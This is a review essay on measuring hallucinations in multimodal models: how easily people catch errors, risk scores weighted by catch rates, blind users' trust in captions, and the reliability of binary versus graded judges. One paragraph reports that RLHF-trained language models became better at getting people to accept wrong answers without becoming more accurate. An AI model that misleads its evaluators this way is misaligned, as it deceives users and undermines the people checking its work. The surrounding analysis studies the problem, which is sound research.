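Pang and colleagues illustrate this with two false claims about a photograph of a boat under a cloudy sky. Everyone who checked the claim that the sky was cloudless noticed the error, but only 20% of those who checked the claim that the boat was made of wood did. The median response time for the claim about wood was 2.3 seconds, so most people seem to have accepted it after a glance, without looking for a mistake.

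Verifiability is how easily a person looking at the image can notice that a claim is wrong. Severity scales try to measure a different property, harm, and the damage an error does depends on both. Suppose one error would do 10 units of harm to anyone who believed it, but 95% of readers notice it. The average harm per reader is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Another error would do only 2 units of harm, but 80% of readers miss it, so the average is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, about three times as much.

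### Obvious and elusive errors

Pang and colleagues collected false claims by having a multimodal model describe images from AMBER in great detail. They told the model to make bold guesses and never to answer "unclear". The resulting test items were short descriptions, some correct and some with exactly one wrong word. Forty volunteers aged 18 to 60 had 15 seconds per item to find the wrong word, or to move on if they thought there was none. Five people judged each pair of image and description, giving 4,470 responses in total.

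The label for each error depends on how many of the five found it and, in one case, on how long they took.

| People who found the error | Median response time | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 of 5 | any | obvious |
| 3 of 5 | 12 seconds or less | neutral |
| 3 of 5 | more than 12 seconds | elusive |
| 0, 1 or 2 of 5 | any | elusive |

Anyone who ran out of time counts as having taken 15 seconds. The final dataset leaves out the neutral errors and has 1,259 items, of which 689 are correct descriptions, 351 contain an obvious error and 219 contain an elusive one. These numbers don't quite fit the procedure, because 4,470 responses at five per pair cover only 894 pairs. At least 365 items can't have had five judgements. They are probably correct descriptions, which don't need a label for verifiability.

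Five people are too few to grade an error reliably. If 60% of people would notice an error, there is a 34% chance that at least four of five volunteers find it and it is labeled obvious, and a 32% chance that at most two do and it is labeled elusive. The labels are much more reliable for errors that nearly everyone or hardly anyone would notice.

Pang and colleagues then used the labels to steer three models. They compared each model's internal activity on descriptions with and without errors, which gave them one pattern for obvious errors and another for elusive ones. Suppressing either pattern made the models less likely to misjudge false descriptions of both kinds. In two of the models, suppressing the "obvious" pattern worked better on both kinds, and in the third, suppressing the "elusive" pattern did. The better intervention's lead was larger on the kind of error it was derived from.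 This supports only a weaker version of the paper's claim that each intervention works best on its own kind of error.

The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" when judging a description, and some of the improvement came from answering "uncertain" more often. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, suppressing the "obvious" pattern lowered the rate of wrong answers on obvious errors by 32 points, but correct answers rose by only 6 points and "uncertain" answers by 26.

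### Weighting errors by how many people miss them

A follow-up from November, *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), turns the volunteers' results into a score. Of the 2,728 items in its dataset, 1,114 concern obvious errors, 715 concern elusive errors and 899 involve no error. This time there were 65 volunteers, again with five per item, and they had 20 seconds for each item. The rules for classing errors as obvious or elusive stayed the same. The models' tasks include yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, short answers and corrections of false statements.

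The risk score gives each wrong answer a weight equal to the share of people who failed to catch the error:

weight = 1 − share of people who caught the error

risk = sum of the weights of the wrongly answered questions ÷ number of questions

This small example has four false claims about the boat photograph. The catch rates for the sky and the wood come from the April study, and the rest is invented.

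| False claim | People who caught it | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sky is cloudless | 100% | 0.0 | accepts | rejects |
| A dog is on the deck | 80% | 0.2 | accepts | rejects |
| The rope is tied to the left post | 40% | 0.6 | rejects | accepts |
| The boat is made of wood | 20% | 0.8 | rejects | accepts |
| **Accuracy** | | | 50% | 50% |
| **Risk** | | | 0.2 ÷ 4 = 0.05 | 1.4 ÷ 4 = 0.35 |

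Both models are right half the time, but model B's risk score is seven times as high. The score is the chance that the model gets a randomly chosen question wrong and a randomly chosen person fails to notice.

An error that everyone catches has a weight of zero, so a model could make any number of such errors without raising its risk score. The score therefore needs to appear alongside accuracy, as it does in the paper. The score also doesn't measure harm, so a wrong dose on a medicine label and a wrong material for a boat count the same if equally many people miss them.

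As with the risk levels in UniHall, the weight is set for each question, whatever the model answers. Answering that the boat is made of chocolate would therefore count as much as answering "wood", although nobody would believe it. This matters less for yes-or-no questions, where a model that gets the question wrong accepts the same claim that the volunteers judged.

### Training that removes the errors people would have caught

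The follow-up's main result concerns reinforcement learning, in which a marker scores a model's answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The ordinary version rewards only correct answers. The paper's version also penalises wrong answers, more heavily when fewer people caught the error. The penalty grows while the model's measured risk is above a set limit and shrinks when the risk is below it.

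These are the results for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B:

| | Before training | Ordinary training | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on obvious items | 53.4% | 80.6% | 82.0% |
| Accuracy on elusive items | 32.7% | 56.8% | 65.1% |
| Risk | 0.232 | 0.146 | 0.118 |
| Errors in descriptions that people detected | 70.0% | 60.0% | 77.2% |
| Average time people took to judge them | 12.4 s | 13.2 s | 11.8 s |
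| Captions with an invented object (CHAIR) | 29.6% | 28.8% | 28.2% |

For the two rows on human detection, all three versions of the model described the same images. The team picked 100 sentences with errors from each version's descriptions. Ten people judged whether each sentence matched its image, without knowing which version had written it.

Ordinary training made the model much more accurate, but people caught fewer of the remaining errors. The training cut errors by 58% on obvious items and by 36% on elusive ones. If it had a similar effect on the model's descriptions, the remaining errors would be harder to spot on average, even if no single error had become harder to spot and the model had not learned to hide its mistakes.

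Ordinary training lowered risk from 0.232 to 0.146, so overall the model made fewer errors that people would overlook, though the paper's title could suggest it made more. A user is better off with the trained model unless the improvement leads them to stop checking.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report a more worrying result for text-only models, which they trained with rewards based on human preferences. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24% for questions about long texts and 18% for programming. The training can't have caused this just by removing the obvious errors first, because the models were no more accurate than before. The follow-up used a different kind of reward,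 based on whether answers matched a reference.

The last row of the table matters most for the choice of metric. The ordinary and weighted versions score almost the same on CHAIR, with invented objects in 28.8% and 28.2% of captions. They also score within 0.3 points of each other on HallusionBench, which also uses right-or-wrong marking. Yet people caught 60% of one version's errors and 77% of the other's, a difference that a binary metric would not have shown.

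The human test used only ten judges, 100 errors per version and one base model. If catch rates vary between sentences with a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two sets of 100 sentences has a margin of error of about eight points. The 17-point gap between the two trained versions is well above that margin. The 10-point fall after ordinary training is only just above it, and the weighted version's 7-point gain over the untrained model is within it.

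The design could also have inflated all three detection rates. There was only one correct sentence for every ten with an error, and the results exclude the correct ones. A judge who marked every sentence as wrong would have detected 100% of the errors, just as a model that always says yes has perfect recall on POPE. This bias should affect all three versions about equally, since the judges did not know which was which. A harder problem is that a sentence could contain several errors, which would make it easier to reject. If the weighted version put more errors in each sentence, its detection rate would rise even if no single error were easier to see.

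Weighted training raised accuracy on elusive items by 9.7 points over ordinary training for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A simpler version with a constant penalty did almost as well for LLaVA-OneVision, scoring 63.8% on those items, so most of that model's gain seems to come from the weights rather than from adjusting the penalty during training. Human judges saw only LLaVA-OneVision's descriptions, so it is unknown whether the Qwen models' errors also became easier to notice.

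### The type of error is a poor guide

In the April study, Pang and colleagues describe obvious errors as invented objects and clear mismatches in the scene, and elusive ones as mistakes about fine attributes, materials or local relations. This suggests that the type of error might predict how hard it is to notice. If it always did, a benchmark could estimate verifiability without asking anyone.

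The follow-up, however, sorted the words that people had to check into six types, including objects, attributes, actions and numbers, and found a very similar mix of types for obvious and elusive errors. For one photograph of a boy with a goose, all the volunteers rejected a toy gun that was not there, but only 40% noticed when the description called the boy's pacifier a blue candy. Both errors are about objects. A wrong object is easy to miss if it resembles something in the image, which fits the results on look-alikes in PVFH-Bench.

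A count of errors by type, such as ZINA's, therefore can't replace data from people. But a low catch rate can mean either that people missed an error or that they didn't think it was worth reporting. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* itself notes that the boat's material is difficult to determine from the image, so a volunteer who accepted "wooden" may have missed a visible clue or reasonably decided that the boat could be wood. Another elusive error in both papers is a "black beret" that is really a black knitted cap, which some people might not consider a mistake worth reporting. RePOPE would probably have marked some of these cases as ambiguous and dropped them, whereas the risk score gives them some of the highest weights.

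### Time and knowledge

Moving the response-time cut-off from 12 seconds to anywhere between 8 and 16 changes fewer than 5% of the labels, because it affects only errors that exactly three of five people caught. The overall time limit could matter more. Unanswered items count as misses, so an error that takes 25 seconds to find will look elusive even if everyone would eventually find it. More time wouldn't necessarily have helped with the wooden boat, since people spent only a couple of seconds on it.

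In another respect, these experiments probably overstate how well people catch errors, because the volunteers knew to look for mistakes. Someone reading a description of a holiday photo may not compare it with the photo at all. A clerk checking an insurance claim against a picture of a damaged car has more time and a reason to be suspicious. People would catch the same error at different rates in these settings.

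Catch rates also depend on what people know. Pang and colleagues recruited volunteers from fields such as mathematics, design and computer science so that no single field would dominate. The rates are therefore averages for people without special knowledge of the images. A boat builder would presumably do better than 20% on the wooden boat, and a radiologist would notice errors about an X-ray that these volunteers could not. A hospital using the risk score would need catch rates from its own staff.

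Research on text-only chatbots gives some idea of how people decide what to check. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Of those who used such tools, 68% said they had come across hallucinations and 14% were unsure. About 11% said they adjusted their trust to the situation, for example by trusting answers less for important decisions. One respondent said they would never rely on ChatGPT for important questions, "especially in areas where I have no knowledge myself".

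That is a sensible policy, but it works only if people can tell when a question is important and when they know too little about the subject. A survey also can't measure how many errors people miss, because they can report only the ones they noticed.

### Readers who cannot see the image

Verifiability depends on the reader being able to see the image, and many people use multimodal models because they can't. Apps such as Be My AI and Seeing AI describe photographs to blind people and people with low vision, who may use the apps to read a label or find a door. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) notes that these users cannot independently confirm whether the output is accurate.

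In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues showed six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with automatic image captions, four of which were completely wrong. The participants tended to believe the captions even though the researchers had warned them that some would be wrong. One said, "I have to trust them because I don't have any form of reference".

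When a caption did not fit the tweet, participants often invented a story that connected the two. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton wrote that some people may say "our best days are behind us". The photograph showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant guessed that the skateboarder was an older man, which would explain the text. Although she had said that she trusted the captions only about half the time and asked her daughter before sharing a photo, she said she would probably have shared this one.

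MacLeod and colleagues then tested different wordings with 100 blind or visually impaired people. Some captions came with a statement of confidence, such as an 80% chance that the image shows a cat, and others with a statement of doubt, such as a 20% chance that the caption is wrong. The statements of doubt lowered trust in captions that did not fit the tweet, from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale, but made no difference to trust in captions that did fit.

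The effect is small and does not extend to plausible errors. One caption described a bear swimming, which fitted the tweet's request for wildlife photos, but the picture showed two otters. The confidence figures were also unreliable. The captioning system gave a 98% chance that a picture of an alligator on a golf course showed a horse on a green field.

Blind people have other ways to check. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people, who described trying out apps in familiar places where mistakes would do little harm, using their other senses, asking sighted people and comparing several apps. These methods don't catch every error. A person can tell a tin from a bag of crisps by touch, but not a tin of tomato soup from a tin of beans. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which blind and low-vision people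 tested an object recogniser on common foods. They caught only half of its errors, even after repeated attempts, possibly because many of the products had similar shapes and sizes.

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app based on GPT-4o to use in their daily lives for two weeks in late 2024. The app first described each photo in one sentence, and 92% of these descriptions contained no hallucination. Participants could then ask questions. For 122 (22%) of the 549 questions that could be answered from the photo, the app's answer contained false information. The rate was 35% for questions about text, where errors included wrong cooking times and medicine doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

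Participants nevertheless rated the information 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness. They gave it one of the two lowest ratings in only 26 of their 446 completed surveys. Surveys and questions don't match one to one, but if people had noticed most of the 122 false answers, there would surely have been more low ratings. The low ratings typically came when someone discovered a mistake straight away, by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. One participant, for instance, got the answer that there was no blue mould on some cheese, but a friend standing nearby could see some.

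How easily someone notices a wrong dose depends on whether they can read the label. A sighted person holding the box can check the number in a second or two. For someone who can't read the label, "100 mg" and "200 mg" are equally believable, and the mistake could be dangerous. The participants were experienced users of such apps, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone.

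### Making errors easier to notice

One way to help people notice errors is to show them where models disagree. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out unreliable claims about nine difficult images. Depending on the image, participants received a single description, a list of nine descriptions (three each from GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude), or a merged version that pointed out the differences. Each row in the table covers 45 trials, and the middle columns count claims that participants flagged as false or speculative.

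| Participants received | Claims flagged per image | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Perceived reliability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| A list of nine | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| A merged version | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged almost five times as many claims with the merged version as with a single description. This overstates how much better they became at finding errors, because nine descriptions contain more false claims than one. Their flags were also right more often, 88% of the time with the merged version compared with 78% for a single description, so they were not simply suspicious of everything.

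People who saw a single description most often called something unreliable because it lacked detail, so a model that invents plenty of detail would not arouse that suspicion. When people saw several descriptions, they based more than nine in ten flags on inconsistencies between them. Comparing descriptions should therefore fail when all the models make the same mistake, which is quite possible if they have learned similar associations about what belongs in a scene.

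These results also suggest that the risk score should be different for blind users. If a reader can't catch any errors, every weight is 1 and the score equals the ordinary error rate. Pang and colleagues criticise POPE and MME for counting all errors equally, but for such a reader this would be the right way to account for verifiability, though the errors would still differ in harm.

Blind readers catch some errors, especially ones that clash with the context, such as Chen and colleagues' example of an accordion in a description of a kitchen. A fork wrongly reported on a dinner table fits the context, as do most of the absent objects in POPE's adversarial set. A sighted person could rule out most of these objects at a glance, but they are probably among the hardest errors for a blind reader to notice.

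## Whether graded scores measure hallucination better

Weighting errors by harm, or by how easily people notice them, helps only if the grades are reliable. A judge model that scores the same answer 5 out of 10 today and 8 tomorrow adds noise rather than detail. Psychologists check their own tests for such faults, and *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same methods to six hallucination tests, including POPE and two graded tests, MMHal-Bench and GAVIE.

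### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what its designers want to measure. Yan and colleagues check each property in two ways, in a framework they call HQM (Hallucination benchmark Quality Measurement):

- Test-retest reliability: run the same test twice with different random seeds and correlate the two sets of scores.
- Parallel-forms reliability: rewrite the prompts and correlate the new scores with the old ones.
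- Content validity: have people check a sample of the questions, and calculate the share with a clear and correct reference answer.
- Criterion validity: have people mark a sample of the models' answers, and correlate their results with the automatic scores.

The correlations cover 20 checkpoints (trained versions) of nine models, including LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly. GPT-4o scored the tests that need a judge model.

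| Test | What the score records | Repeated | Reworded | Against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | right or wrong | 0.9996 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, yes-or-no part | right or wrong | 0.9986 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER, captions | share of objects invented | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR, captions | share of objects invented | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal-Bench | grade from a judge | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
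| GAVIE | grade from a judge | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

Content validity was 0.84 for POPE, close to the 85% of its labels that Neuhaus and Hein found neither wrong nor ambiguous.

The yes-or-no tests gave nearly identical results when repeated and agreed well with people's judgments, but their scores changed greatly when Yan and colleagues reversed the questions. The graded tests agreed less well with people's judgments, but rewording the questions changed their scores much less. For MMHal-Bench, rewording changed the scores no more than rerunning the test did.

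The caption tests were also unreliable when the prompt was reworded, although they use neither yes-or-no questions nor grades. When the prompt changed from "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image.", one version of InstructBLIP went from 105 words per caption to 10, and its share of invented objects on AMBER fell from 15.1% to 3.7%. The table therefore compares question formats as much as it compares binary and graded marking.

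Correlations based on 20 checkpoints are also imprecise. MMHal-Bench's correlation of 0.75 with human judgments could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.90, and POPE's 0.96 anywhere from 0.91 to 0.99. Those ranges should be wider, because several checkpoints belong to the same model family and are not independent. The gap between the two correlations is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

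### Reversing POPE's questions

Yan and colleagues made a parallel form of POPE by rewriting each question in the negative, which reversed the correct answer. For example, "Is there a fork in the image?" might become "Is there no fork in the image?" Qwen-VL-7B, an early model from Alibaba, answered 79% of the original questions correctly but only 50% of the reversed ones, no better than guessing.

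Yan and colleagues published the accuracy and yes ratio of four models on both forms. Since half the objects are present, the last two columns can be calculated from those figures.

| Model | Accuracy, original → reversed | Yes ratio, original → reversed | Reversed: yes when object absent (right) | Reversed: yes when object present (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-7B | 79% → 50% | 33% → 2% | 2% | 2% |
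| Otter | 66% → 46% | 76% → 80% | 77% | 84% |
| MiniGPT4-Llama2 | 55% → 46% | 88% → 82% | 78% | 86% |
| MiniGPT4-Vicuna-7B | 55% → 50% | 20% → 18% | 18% | 19% |

The paper attributes these drops to a fixed habit of saying yes or no. That explains part of the pattern, since Otter mostly said yes to both forms of the question and MiniGPT4-Vicuna-7B mostly said no to both. It doesn't explain Qwen-VL-7B, whose yes ratio fell from 33% to 2%. On the original questions, this model said yes for 62% of the objects that were present and only 3% of those that were absent, so it could evidently recognize many of the present objects.

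Trouble with negation is a likely reason. A model that handled the reversed questions correctly should answer yes more often when the object is absent, but none of the four did. Otter and MiniGPT4-Llama2 answered yes slightly more often when the object was present, as if the question had not contained the "no". The answers can also be ambiguous in English, since a person who answers "no" to "Is there no fork?" may well mean that there isn't one.

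Other tests confirm that multimodal models are bad at negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) turned 7,379 questions about images into negative ones, such as "Who did not write this book?", with two possible answers each. The accuracy of 20 models fell by 29.7 points on average, and the best of them, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%. People answered 89% of a sample correctly, and all their mistakes came from a lack of specialist knowledge or faulty questions rather than from misreading the negation.

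Newer models still have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a "not" to questions that eight models had answered correctly. The models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. For questions about photographs from GQA, GPT-5.6 Luna did so 39% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 26%. Models repeated themselves more often when they had been more confident of the original answer. The questions were open-ended ("What is not the capital of Spain?"), and a model might mistake such an odd "not" for a typo, so the rates may be lower for yes-or-no questions.

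POPE's 0.36 therefore reflects difficulty with negation as well as a bias towards one answer. MMHal-Bench and GAVIE had an easier test, because Yan and colleagues only replaced their wording with synonyms. The comparison would have been fair if they had reworded POPE in the same way. The result shows that a POPE score does not carry over to negative questions, which matters little to someone who will only ask positive ones.

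### What agreement with people means here

The human markers in HQM made a binary judgement of whether an answer contained anything inconsistent with the image, which puts graded scores at a disadvantage. Suppose model A makes trivial errors in 40 of 100 answers and model B makes serious errors in 30. The human markers would rank model B first, while a perfect severity score would rank model A first. HQM would count this disagreement against the score's validity.

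This objection is only a partial defense of MMHal-Bench and GAVIE, since neither grades harm. On MMHal-Bench, two answers without errors can be three grades apart because one is more informative, which may cause some of the disagreement with human marks. Yan and colleagues instead conclude that grading hallucinations consistently is too difficult for current language models. They could have separated the two explanations by having people use the same 0 to 6 scale, or by reducing GPT-4o's grades to "hallucination" and "no hallucination" before comparing them with the human marks.

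Random noise in the grades does not fully explain the disagreement. A test whose repeated runs correlate at 0.88 can still correlate at up to about 0.94 (the square root of 0.88) with a perfect standard, well above MMHal-Bench's 0.75.

POPE's 0.96 shows only that the program marks POPE answers much as a person would. People and the program marked the same short answers, so their marks should differ only when a label is wrong or a model adds a false explanation after its yes or no. The 0.96 is not evidence that POPE predicts hallucination elsewhere, and the correlations were close to zero in the comparisons with free descriptions.

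### HQH: a binary verdict and a count

Yan and colleagues built their own benchmark, HQH, to combine free answers with simpler marking. It has 4,000 questions about photographs, 500 for each of eight subjects: existence, count, colour, action, spatial relations, comparisons, surroundings and written text. A language model drafted the questions from existing annotations, and people removed the faulty ones. GPT-4o then marks each answer in two steps. It decides whether the main answer matches the reference, and it counts any further claims that contradict the image. This gives three scores:

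main hallucination rate = wrong main answers ÷ all answers

extra hallucinations = further false claims ÷ all answers

overall hallucination rate = answers with either kind of error ÷ all answers

If a model correctly says that a bus is red but adds that two people are waiting for it when nobody is there, the main answer is right, the count of extra claims goes up by one, and the answer counts as hallucinated overall. GPT-4o checks the answer against written annotations without seeing the image, so it can catch an extra claim only if the annotations contradict it.

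| Model | Main answer wrong | Extra false claims per 100 answers | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 22 | 37.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 35.5% | 12 | 38.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 32.0% | 25 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 40.1% | 4 | 40.3% |
| GLM-4V-9B | 32.1% | 44 | 42.2% |

GLM-4V-9B got the main answer right far more often than Qwen-VL-7B but ranks below it overall because it added so many false claims. These spoiled about 15% of its otherwise correct answers. Even a short tag in the prompt can change how many false claims a model adds. Shikra-7B added 33 per 100 answers without its question-answering tag and 3 with it.

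In HQM's checks, HQH scored 0.998 when repeated, 0.99 when reworded and 0.96 for agreement with people. It matched POPE on agreement with people and held up better under rewording. These figures are for the hallucination rate, a binary measure, so they show that a judge model can mark free-form answers as right or wrong. They give little evidence about the count of extra claims.

HQH's advantage in reliability may also have nothing to do with how it marks answers. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, and a longer test averages out more noise. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychometrics, predicts the reliability of a test that is k times as long as one with reliability r:

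new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.883 and k = 4,000 ÷ 96, the result is 0.997, so a graded test with as many questions as HQH should be about as repeatable as HQH. But more questions would not make the grades match human judgments more closely if the scale measures something else. HQH's higher criterion validity (0.96 versus 0.75) is therefore the stronger argument for it.

Both reliability figures also depend on how much the models' scores differ. If the scores were half as far apart and the noise stayed the same, a retest correlation of 0.90 would fall to about 0.69. POPE's correlation would stay above 0.99, although that only means the same faulty labels lower the same models' scores on every run.

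### Judge models since GPT-4o

Recent studies that compare judge models with people mostly use binary verdicts, and agreement is fairly high. In *HALP* (2026), GPT-4 matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 answers about images. GPT-4o matched human labels on 91% of 180 text-only answers in *CrossHallu* (2026).

Agreement is lower for claims that are partly supported. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared several newer judges with a human annotator on 102 claims and found agreement between 80% and 90%. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. Two people who both marked 49 of the claims agreed on 88% of them, about as often as the better judges agreed with the annotator.

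*Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), which covers satellite and aerial images, found that its three model judges agreed with their own majority vote more than with people. GPT-5.2 matched that majority on 95% of answers. The paper attributes the difference to borderline cases, such as unclear regions of an image. Another reason is that each judge's own vote counts towards the majority, which makes agreement more likely.

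The most detailed evidence on graded scores comes from *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), though it covers only text. Six judge models and 12 people rated the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the average human and average model rating, where 1 is perfect, was 0.85, 0.81 and 0.84 respectively. The finer scales did not improve agreement, and the researchers recommend 0–5. They did not test a binary scale.

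Those averages hide large differences between tasks. On the 0–5 scale, agreement between people and models was 0.91 for judging whether two sentences mean the same but only 0.58 for rating summaries. The models also agreed poorly with each other about summaries, and the reliability of their average rating was 0.57, compared with 0.93 for the people. The people's figure is higher partly because there were twice as many of them. For a single rater, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates a reliability of about 0.53 for a person and 0.18 for a model, so one person's grade was not very dependable either.

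In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), judge models gave exactly the same rating as people for 35% to 70% of items, depending on the task, and came within one point for 85% to 100%. The check used only 20 items and did not concern hallucination, but it illustrates why raw agreement on grades is not comparable to raw agreement on yes-or-no verdicts. Two people guessing at random would agree half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five.

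### Three grades for experts and two for the machine

*RSHallu*, a benchmark for satellite and aerial images, used both graded and two-option scores but did not compare them directly. Its experts gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, while its automatic judge, Qwen-VL-Max, could choose only between two options. The paper's reason is that choosing between two options is easier than choosing among three, and so likely to be more accurate, but it did not test this by also having the judge use three grades.

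Experts gave the middle grade, 0.5, when they could not tell whether an answer contained a hallucination, for instance because the image was too blurred. The grade did not mark a milder error, so averaging the scores treats doubt as half a hallucination. A model whose answers the experts could never decide about would score 50%, the same as a model with half its answers plainly right and the rest plainly wrong.

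The wording of the judge's instructions mattered even with two options. When Qwen-VL-Max was asked whether an answer was accurate, its hallucination-free rates differed from the experts' by 6.4% on average, compared with 10.0% when it was asked whether a hallucination was present. Without an instruction to reason step by step, the differences were 11.2% and 13.0%, respectively.

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in such totals. For questions about relations between objects, the best version was still off by 27%. The experts ranked mPLUG-Owl3 first and VHM, a model specialised in such images, second, while the judge ranked Qwen2-VL first and VHM fourth. Chance could explain the difference in order, because the experts' top four models were within two points of each other and the experts marked only 300 answers per model, while the judge marked all 2,023.

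### People disagree about errors too

Raters still disagree when they give yes-or-no verdicts. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) had three trained annotators mark the false parts of each of 20,000 answers about images, in four languages. On whether an answer contained any hallucination, agreement beyond chance was 0.41 for randomly chosen model answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By their formula, two annotators gave the same verdict on only about 70% of these answers. Agreement beyond chance was 0.46 for answers that a model had selected as likely to contain particular errors, and 0.57 for answers that people had written with a deliberate mistake.

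Annotators had to mark claims that the image could not confirm, such as naming Thailand for a generic tropical beach, but accept inferences that it did support, such as naming Paris when the Eiffel Tower is visible. Many claims fall somewhere between these two cases, so the guidelines left room for interpretation.

A reliable reference answer makes the task much easier. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked text answers against verified facts, and their agreement beyond chance was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models. POPE's questions are closer to this case, since the annotator only looks for one object. Long descriptions are closer to the case without a reliable reference, where disagreement is already large, and grading their errors would add a second source of it.

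Random disagreement distorts a ranking less than consistent bias does, because it averages out over many answers. A judge that is strict about overstatement will lower every model's score, but it will lower scores the most for models that make many borderline claims.

### The case for binary marking, and the replies

Li and colleagues designed POPE to be "stable, fair and flexible", and one practical advantage of its binary marking is that a simple program can do it. Jayakumar and Thilak ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on all 9,000 questions in 76 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Without reference answers, Qwen-VL-Max took about an hour per model to mark the 2,023 free-form answers in *RSHallu*. A small checker took under five minutes, but its results differed from the experts' by 28%, compared with 12% for Qwen-VL-Max.

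Binary marks are also easy to check. Anyone can look at a photograph and dispute the label "fork", which is how Neuhaus and Hein corrected POPE. A score of 4 out of 10 is much harder to dispute. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of language models, describes an attempt to define five grades for certain criteria. The developers found the distinctions too fine even for experts, so they used two grades.

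The third advantage, comparability, is weaker in practice. Jayakumar and Thilak scored Qwen2-VL-7B with the list of yes and no tokens that works for LLaVA-1.5, and its F1 was zero. With the right tokens for that model, its F1 was 84.6 on the adversarial set. Yes-or-no scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same images, labels, prompt and marking code. Graded tests need all of these and a fixed judge model.

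Reliability can also be an argument for graded scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rating computer-written text were more consistent on fine scales than on coarse or binary ones. A binary scale forces raters to put borderline cases on one side or the other, so two people who would have given 5 and 6 out of 10 may give opposite verdicts.

### Building a grade from yes-or-no questions

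The choice is not really between one verdict and one overall grade, because a graded score can be the sum of many binary judgements. Suppose a model misreads the dose on a medicine box. Instead of asking a judge how bad the error is, one could ask three questions, as in this invented example:

| Question | Reads 200 mg as 100 mg | Calls the blue box green |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image contradict the claim? | yes | yes |
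| Could someone act on the claim? | yes | no |
| Could acting on it injure someone? | yes | no |
| Severity | 3 | 1 |

Each answer can be checked, and two judges who disagree can see exactly where. Tests of text-only models already work this way. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, calculates a score out of 100 from pass-or-fail criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that the medical benchmark HealthBench uses 48,562 yes-or-no criteria written by physicians. It also reports that when another team split graded scales into such criteria, raters agreed significantly more.

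The largest reported gain comes from *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions. Its developers replaced free grading with a checklist fixed in advance for each question, and the rank correlation between judge models rose from 0.35 to 0.82. The checklist was not strictly binary, since its verdicts were "met", "partial" and "not met". The developers had not yet compared the judges with human experts. The higher correlation is evidence of reliability only, because judges that follow the same checklist will agree even if it leaves out what matters.

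On UniHall, grades for whole answers matched people's judgements better than averages of scores for individual claims. Averaging can fail to reflect how errors combine, or give a harmless remark as much weight as the answer to the question.

### Arbitrary weights and several scores

A checklist still needs weights, because simply adding up the errors counts them all equally. Critics of graded scores can fairly ask why an injury should count three times as much as a wrong colour rather than ten or a hundred times, but the exact weight often does not change which model scores better. In the earlier example of the shop and the pharmacy, model A made 12 colour errors and misread 2 numbers, while model B made 4 colour errors and misread 6 numbers. If a misread number counts w times as much as a wrong colour, the totals are 12 + 2w and 4 + 6w, which are equal at w = 2. Model A therefore has the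 better score for any pharmacy that considers a misread number more than twice as bad as a wrong colour, whatever exact weight it chooses.

If one model makes fewer errors of every kind, it scores better under any positive weights. If the ranking depends on which reasonable weights are chosen, the data are not enough to determine which model is better, and a single total would hide this.

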